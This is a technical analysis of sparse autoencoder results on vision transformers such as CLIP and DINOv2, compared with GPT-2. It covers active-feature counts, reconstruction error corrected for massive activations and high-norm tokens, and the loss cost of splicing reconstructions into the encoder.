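*Prisma* includes two sets of L1 SAEs on patch tokens from CLIP's residual stream. One set also includes the CLS token.

| Training tokens | Layers | L1 coefficient | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches and CLS | 0, 1 and 3 to 11 | $10^{-5}$ | 1,111 to 2,068 | 98.0% to 98.6% |
| Patches and CLS | 2 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 718 | 90.6% |
| Patches only | 0 to 9 and 11 | $10^{-12}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 758 to 1,008 | 99% |
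| Patches only | 10 | $10^{-4}$ | 89 | 72% |

Nearly all of these SAEs have an L0 above 768, the number of dimensions in the activation. A code with that many active features does not compress the activation, since 768 are enough to reconstruct it trivially.

The SAE's training objective does not require the surplus features. If a reconstruction uses more than 768 active features, then by a standard result in linear programming, a subset of at most 768 of them can produce the identical vector, with positive strengths whose sum is no larger. The reconstruction error would be the same, and the L1 penalty would be no higher. At layer 4, where L0 is 2,068, at least 1,300 of the active features per token are therefore unnecessary. The SAE still activates them because its encoder calculates all the strengths in one step and does not search for the smallest combination.

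Among the patch-only SAEs, the penalty had almost no effect on L0 except at layer 10. The other eleven coefficients differ by a factor of up to 300,000, yet every L0 lies between 758 and 1,008. The SAEs that include the CLS token have a much stronger penalty and still use more features. At layer 5, for instance, the SAE with the CLS token has an L0 of 1,954 with a coefficient of $10^{-5}$, while the patch-only SAE has an L0 of 966 with a coefficient of $10^{-8}$. The CLS token is only one of 50 tokens, so it cannot account for the difference. Other training settings, such as the learning rate, probably explain it.

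Initialisation may also affect the number of active features. Joseph and colleagues initialise each encoder as the transpose of its decoder. A random direction has a positive dot product with a centred activation about half the time, so if the biases start near zero, roughly 24,600 of the 49,152 features are active at first. Training has to switch most of them off. With almost no sparsity penalty, little pushes L0 down further once the reconstruction is good, so the final count may mostly reflect how many features training had switched off by then.

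The steering paper shows what happens when only the penalty changes. Joseph and colleagues trained four L1 SAEs on the output of each of the first six MLP blocks. These are the results for two of the blocks:

| L1 coefficient | Layer 0: L0 | Layer 0: explained variance | Layer 3: L0 | Layer 3: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 57 | 89.2% | 417 | 77.7% |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 85 | 91.0% | 573 | 82.3% |
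| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 160 | 94.3% | 973 | 88.6% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 598 | 98.7% | 1,978 | 98.2% |

At layer 0, the strongest penalty gives an L0 within GPT-2's range, and the weakest gives one within the range that the paper reports for CLIP patches, so a patch has no single L0. L0 also depends on the activations. With the same coefficient, the autoencoder at layer 3 uses three to seven times as many features as the one at layer 0, and its error is still larger at the three stronger settings.

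### The same CLIP activations with 64 features

TopK SAEs offer a direct check on whether the hundreds of features are necessary. For the CLS token, *Prisma* reports both an L1 and a TopK version at every layer, with the same dictionary size and the same training images. The contrast is clearest in the last four layers:

| Layer | L1 SAE: L0 | L1 SAE: explained variance | TopK SAE: L0 | TopK SAE: explained variance |
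|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 623 | 76% | 64 | 87% |
| 9 | 522 | 74% | 64 | 85% |
| 10 | 534 | 74% | 64 | 86% |
| 11 | 386 | 65% | 64 | 84% |

The TopK SAEs explain 11 to 19 percentage points more of the variance than the L1 SAEs, with between a sixth and a tenth as many active features. So reconstructing these tokens cannot require as many active features as the L1 SAEs use.

The L1 versions may have stopped training too early. Each CLS-only SAE trained on one pass through ImageNet-1K, which provides about 1.28 million CLS vectors. If the stated batch size of 4,096 refers to vectors, that is about 313 training steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 200. The TopK SAEs had the same schedule, but their encoder enforces sparsity from the first step.

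Patch tokens give a similar result at layer 10, the only layer where *Prisma* has a patch SAE with a strong L1 penalty. That SAE explains 72% of the variance with 89 active features. The TopK SAE in the steering paper explains 82% with 64, although its training data also included the CLS token.

### CLIP and GPT-2 at a similar L0

The TopK SAEs also allow a fairer comparison with GPT-2, because their 64 active features are close to the number Bloom's SAEs use in the second half of the network. Bloom trained on the activation before each layer, whereas Joseph and colleagues trained on the activation after it. The table therefore pairs the SAEs by the number of layers that have run. The last column is CLIP's FVU divided by GPT-2's.

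| Layers run | CLIP: L0 | CLIP: explained variance | GPT-2: L0 | GPT-2: explained variance | FVU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 83% | 19 | 98.1% | 8.8 |
| 4 | 64 | 70% | 33 | 95.8% | 7.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 69% | 50 | 93.9% | 5.1 |
| 8 | 64 | 79% | 65 | 92.6% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 64 | 83% | 54 | 91.1% | 1.9 |
| 11 | 64 | 82% | 59 | 93.3% | 2.7 |

CLIP has the larger error in every row, even though its SAEs have twice as many dictionary entries. This supports the weaker claim that, with a similar number of active features, these SAEs reconstruct image tokens less accurately than text tokens. The gap is large in the early layers and much smaller in the late ones.

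The amount of training differs, though. One pass through ImageNet-1K yields about 64 million token vectors, or 1,300 per dictionary entry, while Bloom's SAEs had about 12,200. The SAEs also differ in type, and a few very long vectors could raise the explained variance in either network.

The type of SAE probably does not explain text's advantage. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, a model card uploaded by an individual, describes TopK SAEs with $k = 50$ on every layer of a small language model. Their explained variance averages 94.9%. The lowest value, 87.3% at the final layer, is still above CLIP's best in the table. The model card is weak evidence because its results have not been independently checked, but they agree with Bloom's.

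A better-trained image SAE nearly closes the gap. Ro and colleagues' SAE on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 has the same activation width and dictionary size as Bloom's SAEs, and it reaches an FVU of 0.099 with only 30 active features. If each doubling of the number of features removes 15% to 20% of the remaining error, as on CLIP's output, this SAE would have an FVU of about 0.08 with 60 features, compared with 0.067 for GPT-2 with 59. That rate comes from a different CLIP model and token type, so the estimate can't establish that the image and text SAEs are equal. But it shows that the larger gaps in the table need not be a fixed property of images.

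### Information density

*Prisma* proposes four explanations for the difference in L0. One is that images are denser in information than text and lack the power-law distribution of natural language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that SAEs reconstruct common sequences of text tokens with less error and fewer active features than rare ones. A very common token can have a dictionary entry to itself, while rarer tokens with similar meanings share one. The paper also finds that 76% of the features in Bloom's layer-8 SAE can each be activated by a single token on its own. Part of GPT-2's low L0 may therefore come from features that mostly identify the current token.

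Unlike text tokens, image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary. Before its first layer, GPT-2 represents each token as the sum of two vectors from fixed lists, one for the token and one for its position. CLIP ViT-B/32 starts from a linear projection of a patch's 3,072 pixel values, which can vary continuously. This difference would explain why the gap between the two networks is widest in the early layers. Later layers mix in information from other tokens, so the identity of the current token should matter less.

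Differences within an image also fit the density explanation. Joseph and colleagues find that patches near the centre have a higher L0 than those near the edge, at every layer up to the last. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that introduced CLIP-Scope, reports that the outer patches in ViT-L/14 are easier to reconstruct throughout training. This is presumably because the main objects in a photograph tend to be in the middle. The post's TopK SAEs fix L0 at 32, so a more complex patch has a larger error rather than a higher L0. The post describes its findings as preliminary.

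The length of the activation vectors is another possible cause of both patterns. If central patches have longer activations, an L1 penalty has less effect on them, so L0 rises. Their squared error would also be larger, and CLIP-Scope reports squared error without dividing it by the variance at each position. Rescaling every activation to the same length before training would separate the two causes.

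### Patch granularity

*Prisma*'s next explanation is that CLIP divides its input into fewer tokens. ViT-B/32 uses about 50 per image, while GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens of text, about 20 times as many. Joseph and colleagues divide 500 active features by 20 and get 25 per patch, which is similar to GPT-2's number per token.

But L0 is already a count per token. The SAE uses 500 features to reconstruct one vector of 768 numbers, however many other vectors the input contains. The division compares whole inputs. An image with 50 tokens and 500 active features on each has 25,000 in total, or about 24 per position when spread over 1,024 positions. A full-length GPT-2 text has between 12,000 and 76,000 in total, so the image's total does fall within the range for text.

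The agreement depends on GPT-2's maximum length, which doesn't measure how much text is equivalent to one image. A passage of 50 tokens would have 600 to 3,700 active features, compared with the image's 25,000. The image's total also depends on the penalty, ranging from about 2,900 to 94,000 across layers and coefficients in the steering paper's MLP results.

More plausibly, ViT-B/32's L0 is high because its larger patches contain more to describe. If so, ViT-B/16 should need clearly fewer features per patch at the same FVU. If it needed only a quarter as many, the total per image would stay the same. Ro and colleagues' good result on ViT-B/16 is consistent with this explanation, but may also come from better training.

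### Token specialisation

CLS tokens and patch tokens play different roles, and *Prisma* suggests that they need different numbers of active features. In the SAEs trained on both kinds of token, the CLS token's L0 rises from 40 at layer 0 to 78 at layer 3, 321 at layer 6, 791 at layer 8 and 1,189 at layer 11. The steering paper places the change from a sparse to a rich representation around layers 6 and 7.

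Some increase in active features makes sense, because the CLS token starts out identical for every image. At layer 0, a few features can describe what all images share. The CLS vector is also shorter there than many patch vectors, so the L1 penalty has a larger effect on it.

In the L1 SAEs trained on CLS tokens alone, L0 falls instead of rising, from 935 at layer 0 to 424 at layer 6 and 386 at layer 11. Explained variance also falls, from 96% at layer 2 to 65% at layer 11. The TopK SAEs are easier to compare across layers because their L0 is always 64, and their explained variance falls from 96% at layers 1 and 2 to 84% at layer 11. In this encoder, the CLS token therefore becomes harder to describe with a fixed number of features, although the L0 counts from the L1 SAEs don't show by how much.

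*Prisma* also cites an extreme L0 of 122,631 for the CLS token of the image encoder used by Kandinsky, an image generator. It divides this by 256 patches to get an adjusted value of about 479, and by 1,024 text tokens to get about 120, which it compares with language models. Both divisions have the same flaw as the one above. The SAE reconstructs only one vector per image, so the L0 should not be divided by the number of patches or tokens.

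The original count is doubtful too. Daujotas trained this SAE on 1.4 million image embeddings, with a dictionary of 163,840 features. Only about 58,000 of those features were active on any image in the dataset, so L0 on those images could not have been higher than about 58,000, less than half the figure in *Prisma*. Daujotas's post gives no L0. If the two groups prepared the embeddings differently, features that were inactive on the original data could have become active, but *Prisma* does not describe its measurement in enough detail to tell.

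This SAE may still be very dense. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) measured an SAE by Daujotas at more than 10,000 active features per image, the most that their software could store. They also measured one of *Prisma*'s SAEs for the CLS token at layer 11 and found an L0 of 916 on ImageNet and 1,008 on a broader set of images. *Prisma*'s own tables list 64, 386 and 1,189 for the CLS token at that layer, depending on the SAE, and none of these matches either measurement. L0 counts from different evaluations evidently need checking before being compared.

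Qin and colleagues also trained a version of CLIP whose output is sparse without an SAE. The number of active entries still depended on a training setting. Lowering the cap on a scaling parameter in the training loss from 50 to 40 reduced the count from 469 to 344 per ImageNet image, while barely changing ImageNet accuracy, which went from 77.1% to 77.0%.

### Training methods from language models

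*Prisma*'s last explanation is that researchers developed SAE training for language models, and that methods designed for images might produce sparser codes. The L1 results do show poor training, but fixing it did not require a method designed for images. TopK, which Gao and colleagues developed on language models, reconstructed CLIP's late CLS tokens better with far fewer features. BatchTopK also came from work on language models, and in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, SAEs trained with it explain 67% to 79% of the variance in ViT-L/14's CLS token with about 20 features.

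Joseph and colleagues also suggest that $k$, the number of active features, may need to be higher because some features in their TopK SAEs still respond to several unrelated things at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. This concerns how easy the features are to interpret, which is separate from reconstruction error. Mixed features could also result from too little training, and *Prisma* does not test whether a higher $k$ reduces the mixing.

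### A matched experiment

Researchers could test whether images need more features by training SAEs on vision and language models under the same conditions and counting the active features each needs to reach the same error. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) uses part of this design. It adjusts SAEs until their reconstruction error roughly matches that of variational autoencoders, another kind of network that compresses data, and then compares the number of active dimensions. The study covers both image data and text embeddings from language models, but it compares the two methods rather than images and text.

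CLIP ViT-B/32 and GPT-2 Small are convenient to compare because they have the same width and number of layers. Researchers could train BatchTopK SAEs with 24,576 features at several depths of each network, with $k = 8, 16, 32, 64, 128$ and 256, using 300 million token vectors. For CLIP, that would take about six million different images if each patch appeared only once, which is feasible since CLIP-Scope used 4.5 million. The researchers would scale the activations the same way for both networks, tune the learning rate separately for each SAE, and score the CLS token and any unusually long vectors apart from the rest.

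The main result would be two curves of FVU against L0 at each depth, one for CLIP patches and one for text tokens. Comparing the number of active features at which each curve reaches a target FVU, such as 0.1, would directly answer the question. A higher curve for CLIP at every L0 would support the claim that patches are harder to describe sparsely. If the curves coincide in the late layers, that would suggest the difference lies mostly in how the two kinds of input enter the network.

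Two more encoders would help explain any gap. ViT-B/16 would test the effect of patch size at the same width. CLIP's text encoder would help separate the effect of images from that of the training task, because GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token and CLIP to match images with captions. If CLIP's text tokens also needed more features than GPT-2's, the training task would be a more likely cause than the images.

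## Do a few very large activations distort the comparison of errors?

A few very large activations do distort the comparison, sometimes severely. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well has a low FVU even if it reconstructs everything else badly. Only some vision transformers have this problem, so a difference in FVU between two networks may mostly reflect which one has the larger outliers.

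### Massive activations in language models

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a number in the residual stream a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. For a short sentence, one layer of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 numbers with a median size of about 0.2. At most four of them are far larger, and the largest is around 2,600. This definition does not suit small models. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) finds the same kind of isolated spike in Pythia-14M, well below both limits.

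In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations always appear in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they appear only at the first token. Their values hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the model's predictions collapsed, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. The network apparently uses them as constants. Later layers put most of their attention on the tokens with these activations.

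A constant should have no variance, but the variance in FVU is taken across tokens, and only a few tokens carry the constant. Suppose that 1% of tokens lie at a distance of 100 from the rest along one direction, and that all other variation adds up to a variance of 1. The gap between the two groups contributes

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99,$$

so 99% of the variance comes from whether a token is one of the special few. An SAE that reconstructed only this distinction would have an FVU of 0.01.

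### High-norm patches and registers

Vision transformers have similar outliers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured the norms of patch tokens at the output of the largest DINOv2 model. Most were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens tend to fall on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background.

A classifier given one high-norm token identifies the aircraft model in a photograph 79% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary patch token. High-norm tokens reveal less about their own position in the image than ordinary ones do. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues argue instead that the large values act as constants, as in language models. Both could be right if each token combines a large constant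 part with a smaller part that depends on the image. The constant part would then dominate the variance.

Registers are extra learned tokens that the network can use for this work instead. Darcet and colleagues trained versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, and the high-norm patches disappeared from the output. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining by finding the neurons that create the high norms and moving their activity to an added token. Some newer designs include registers from the start. *ViT-5* (2026), for example, uses four in every model.

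### Separating the largest direction

Delisle and Tan correct for the outliers by splitting FVU in two. Let $v_1$ be the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and let $w_1$ be its share of the total variance $V$. Any reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ has a part $e_1$ along $v_1$ and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up:

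$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e_1\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2.$$

The variance splits the same way, into $w_1 V$ along $v_1$ and $(1-w_1)V$ elsewhere. Dividing each part of the error by its own part of the variance gives two separate FVUs:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{1} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_1\rVert^2}{w_1 V}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2}{(1-w_1)V}.$$

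Substituting these into the usual definition gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

In their SAEs, the error along $v_1$ makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. Its first principal component holds 99.888% of the variance, and the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total, for an FVU of 0.00037. The content FVU is about $0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33$. The SAEs therefore miss about a third of the variance outside the first component, nearly 900 times the fraction they miss of the total variance.

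The network still depends on the first principal component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing its value with the average raises the loss from 2.58 to 8.44. An SAE has to reconstruct this component, but doing so is easy and reveals little about how well the SAE reconstructs the other directions.

### Content error in language models

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten language models, with 64 active features and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. The training activations came from the middle layer of each model, run on five million tokens of Wikipedia text (WikiText-103). The table gives the scores on separate test text for nine of the models, averaged over three or five training runs. The last column gives the scores for SAEs trained with the first principal component removed.

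| Model | Share of variance in first component | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
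| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

Content FVU ranges from 11% to 33% and ranks the models differently than total FVU does. Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest total FVU but the highest content FVU. Within the Pythia family, content FVU rises steadily with model size, while total FVU does not. The rise is expected, because 64 features have to represent activations with 512 dimensions in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest.

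Delisle and Tan subtract the first principal component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. This lowers content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other eight models. It also cuts the splice cost in Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.115 to 0.065. The Qwen SAEs had been using many of their features on the first component. Even on ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 active features pointed partly along it, compared with about three in GPT-2. In the other models, most of the content error remains, so the outliers hide this error but do not cause most of it.

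The size of the distortion also depends on which tokens an evaluation includes. Leaving out the first token of each text lowers the first component's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% because other tokens have massive activations too.

Rescaling each activation to the same length has a similar effect. For one of the GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues released, content FVU is 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times on rescaled ones. Delisle and Tan scored these SAEs on rescaled activations. They scored three other public collections, Gemma Scope, its successor Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, without start, end and padding tokens:

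| SAEs | Language model | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 35 to 127 | 0.12 to 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 20 to 62 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 to 35 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 | 32 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

These values are more useful baselines for image SAEs than a total FVU below 0.01. They overlap with the 0.10 to 0.30 range typical for CLIP, although the dictionaries, layers and widths differ.

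### Scores on high-norm patches

In a vision transformer, high-norm tokens can appear at different positions, so an evaluation can't remove them by leaving out one position. Ro and colleagues cropped the same picture twice, one patch apart, and found that these tokens moved unpredictably, even though most patches contained identical pixels. They instead scored high-norm tokens separately, using a threshold that they chose for each encoder from its distribution of norms.

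| Encoder | Norm threshold | FVU on high-norm tokens | L0 on high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 60 | 0.021 | 13.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 100 | 0.042 | 14.2 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | 100 | 0.028 | 16.4 |
| DINOv2-B | 100 | 0.001 | 7.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 100 | 0.001 | 15.3 |
| DINOv2-G | 150 | 0.002 | 28.7 |
| DeiT3-S | 500 | 0.081 | 20.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 500 | 0.101 | 10.2 |
| DeiT3-L | 1,000 | 0.096 | 16.1 |
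| SigLIP2-B | 150 | 0.001 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP2-L | 150 | 0.001 | 13.6 |
| SigLIP2-G | 300 | 0.001 | 10.2 |

In every encoder, the SAE reconstructs high-norm tokens better than it reconstructs the full set of tokens, and it uses fewer active features to do so. The FVU on high-norm tokens is 0.021 for CLIP-B/16, 0.001 for DINOv2-B and 0.101 for DeiT3-B, compared with 0.099, 0.039 and 0.215 on all tokens. The contrast is weakest in DeiT3, which may partly explain why that family has the highest FVU on all tokens.

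These scores are uncertain for two reasons. Ro and colleagues give no formula for the variance on the high-norm subset, so they may have measured it around the mean of the high-norm tokens or around the mean of all tokens. If high-norm tokens resemble one another, the subset's own mean gives a smaller variance and therefore a higher FVU. The scores also depend on the threshold for calling a token high-norm. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model, which selects some tokens even in an encoder with no distinct high-norm group.

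If both scores use the mean of all tokens, the FVU on ordinary patches follows from a weighted average. Let $h$ be the share of the total variance that comes from high-norm tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{all}} - h\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{high}}}{1-h}.$$

For CLIP-B/16, the ordinary patches would have an FVU of 0.18 if $h$ were 50%, and 0.41 if it were 80%. Ro and colleagues do not report $h$, so their actual FVU is unknown. But the FVU of 0.099 for all tokens probably understates the error for the patches that show the objects in a picture.

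### A corrected score for DINOv2

Delisle and Tan also measured content FVU on a vision encoder, DINOv2-base. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch tokens after layer 8, with 6,144 features and an L0 of 32, and repeated the experiment with registers. When they added registers at test time, they redirected 2 or 50 neurons.

| Version of DINOv2-base | Longest patch relative to median | Share of variance in first component | Total FVU | Content FVU |
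|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Test-time register, 2 neurons | 19 | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Test-time register, 50 neurons | 2.3 | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with four registers | 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Total FVU is 33 times as high for the encoder trained with registers as for the standard one, but content FVU differs by less than a third. A comparison of SAEs on older and newer encoders could therefore show a large decline in quality that comes almost entirely from the registers.

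Content FVU also rises when registers remove the outliers, even in the test-time versions, which keep the encoder's original weights. One likely reason is that high-norm patches also add some easily reconstructed variance outside the first principal component. If so, the standard encoder's content FVU of 0.343 still understates the error on ordinary patches, and the value of about 0.43 with 50 redirected neurons is a better estimate.

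The SAEs were trained on only 512 CIFAR-100 images, which gave about 131,000 patch vectors, or 21 per dictionary entry. The small training set may cause part of the error on the test images, so the absolute values matter less than the contrast between total and content FVU.

### Is text still easier to reconstruct?

The closest text result is an SAE on GPT-2, which has the same width as DINOv2-base. With 32 active features and 3,072 dictionary entries, Delisle and Tan report a total FVU of 0.0083 and a content FVU of 0.183. The apparent advantage of text depends heavily on the metric and the version of the encoder:

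| DINOv2-base compared with GPT-2 | Ratio of total FVUs | Ratio of content FVUs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Trained with four registers | 51 | 2.4 |

Total FVU gives a reasonable comparison between the standard encoder and GPT-2 only because their first principal components happen to hold about the same share of the variance. Content FVU is roughly twice as high for images as for text in both versions. That gap is uncertain because the GPT-2 SAE trained on 38 times as many distinct vectors and had half as many dictionary entries.

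The comparison between CLIP ViT-B/32 and Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs needs the same correction, but neither has a published content FVU. Around the middle of the network, Bloom's SAEs have an FVU of about 0.07, much higher than Delisle and Tan's 0.0044 at a similar L0. Bloom's evaluation therefore probably gave massive activations less weight, though they may still have lowered the FVU.

Delisle and Tan found a content FVU of 0.141 for GPT-2 with 64 features, using a dictionary an eighth the size of Bloom's. In their experiments, doubling the dictionary lowered content FVU by 12% to 15%, so a dictionary of Bloom's size would have a content FVU of roughly 0.10. At the same depth, CLIP ViT-B/32 has a total FVU of 0.22 with 64 features. By this estimate, CLIP's error would be about twice GPT-2's, compared with about three times in the published scores. If ViT-B/32 has high-norm patches, correcting its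 score as well would widen the gap again.

No published study appears to report a content FVU for CLIP. Researchers could calculate one for existing SAEs by removing the first principal component of the activations from both the error and the variance.

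## How much performance does a vision encoder lose when reconstructions replace its activations?

Replacing one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions usually raises a vision encoder's loss only slightly. *Prisma* reports the clearest figures for DINO-B, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. The intact model's loss is 1.885 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). Using reconstructions adds 0.113 nats at layer 1 and 0.093 at layer 8, while zeroing a layer adds more than 5. For CLIP ViT-B/32, *Prisma* reports a loss recovered of 98% to 100% at nearly every layer, but that loss varies over such a narrow range that the percentages are a poor measure of the damage.

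### The compressed loss scale for CLIP

CLIP ViT-B/32 has an intact loss of 6.762 on this scale and a zero-ablation loss of 6.908. The zero-ablation loss is $\ln(1000)$, the loss of a classifier that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability. The whole range between the two losses is only 0.146 nats, so the intact network's loss is barely better than that of a uniform guess, even though the network classifies well over half of ImageNet's photographs correctly.

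A missing scale factor would explain this. CLIP's cosine similarities lie close together, so CLIP normally multiplies them by a learned factor $\tau$, about 100 in the released models, before the softmax. If $s_j$ is the image's similarity to class $j$ and $c$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$L = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{\tau s_j} - \tau s_c .$$

Without the factor, $\tau = 1$. Because the similarities differ so little, the loss is then approximately

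$$L \approx \ln(1000) - (s_c - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all classes. An intact loss of 6.762 means that the correct class leads the average class by about 0.146. That is a plausible lead for CLIP, whose similarities are often around 0.3 for a matching caption and 0.15 for an unrelated one. The missing factor is an inference from these numbers, not a documented fact.

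A second set of results supports the inference. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so without scaling, the loss over 1,000 classes must fall between

$$\ln(1 + 999e^{-2}) = 4.91 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln(1 + 999e^{2}) = 8.91 .$$

Joseph and colleagues report losses of 6.762 and 6.908 for their TopK SAEs on the residual stream, both within these limits. For their L1 SAEs on the MLP outputs of the same encoder, they report an intact loss of about 3.41 and one zero-ablation loss of 16.3. Both are outside the limits, so the two sets of results must come from different loss calculations.

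Wrong answers can be hard to see on the compressed scale. In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a tabby cat is slightly closer to "tabby" than to "tiger cat", and splicing in the reconstruction reverses the order.

| | Similarity to "tabby" | Similarity to "tiger cat" | Similarity to each other class | Loss with $\tau = 1$ | Loss with $\tau = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.154 | 6.762 | 0.31 |
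| Spliced | 0.297 | 0.300 | 0.154 | 6.765 | 0.85 |

If zero ablation gives a loss of 6.908 in both cases, the loss recovered is 98% without the factor and 92% with it, though the classifier now gets the image wrong either way. Without the factor, the loss depends almost entirely on how far the correct class scores above the average class, and most of the 1,000 classes are obviously wrong. Accuracy depends on how far the correct class scores above the highest-scoring wrong class, and that margin can be far smaller.

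### Eleven identical losses

With 64 active features, the TopK SAEs on CLIP's residual stream leave 17% to 32% of the variance unexplained. Yet Joseph and colleagues report that replacing the activations with reconstructions gives a loss of 6.762 at all eleven layers. This matches the original model's loss to three decimals, so the loss recovered is 100.0%.

The compressed scale doesn't fully account for this. Suppose that the reconstruction error moves the encoder's output in directions unrelated to the captions. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the intact and spliced outputs, every image-caption similarity shrinks by the factor $c$, and the loss rises by about

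$$0.146\,(1 - c).$$

The rise would stay below 0.001 nats only if $c$ were above 0.993. The paper's tables also include a second cosine similarity, which appears to compare these two outputs and is 1.0 for all eleven SAEs. The L1 SAE on the first MLP output explains 89% of the variance, yet its similarity is only 0.978. Replacing the entire residual stream with a worse reconstruction should disturb the output at least as much as replacing one component.

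Later layers might correct some of the reconstruction error, but that cannot explain the result at layer 11, the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation and a linear projection. The projection uses only the CLS token, so CLIP's output depends almost directly on the error in that token and is unaffected by errors in the patch tokens at this layer.

Another possibility is that the evaluation added the reconstruction error back, which would leave the loss unchanged. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm this, but they are too uniform to be good evidence that the reconstructions preserve CLIP's performance. Measuring accuracy without adding the error back would show whether they do.

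### Splice costs in the MLP blocks

The L1 SAEs on CLIP's MLP outputs give more informative losses. Each SAE's reconstruction replaces the output of one MLP block, while the rest of the residual stream passes through unchanged. The table shows the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on all tokens with the strongest sparsity penalty, $10^{-4}$, and 49,152 features each.

| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Intact loss | Spliced loss | Zero-ablation loss | Splice cost | Loss recovered |
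|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 89.2% | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 0.089 | 90.4% |
| 1 | 250 | 81.7% | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 1.107 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 294 | 81.7% | 3.411 | 3.541 | 6.176 | 0.130 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 417 | 77.7% | 3.415 | 3.497 | 4.581 | 0.082 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 406 | 77.1% | 3.409 | 3.481 | 4.789 | 0.072 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 368 | 76.8% | 3.409 | 3.470 | 5.142 | 0.061 | 96.5% |

Loss recovered is nearly the same at layers 0 and 1, but splicing in the reconstructions increases the loss twelve times as much at layer 1. Loss recovered measures this increase relative to the one from zeroing the MLP output, which is so large at layer 1 that an increase of more than a nat is small by comparison. Choosing between the two SAEs by loss recovered would therefore slightly favor the layer 1 SAE, despite the greater harm it does.

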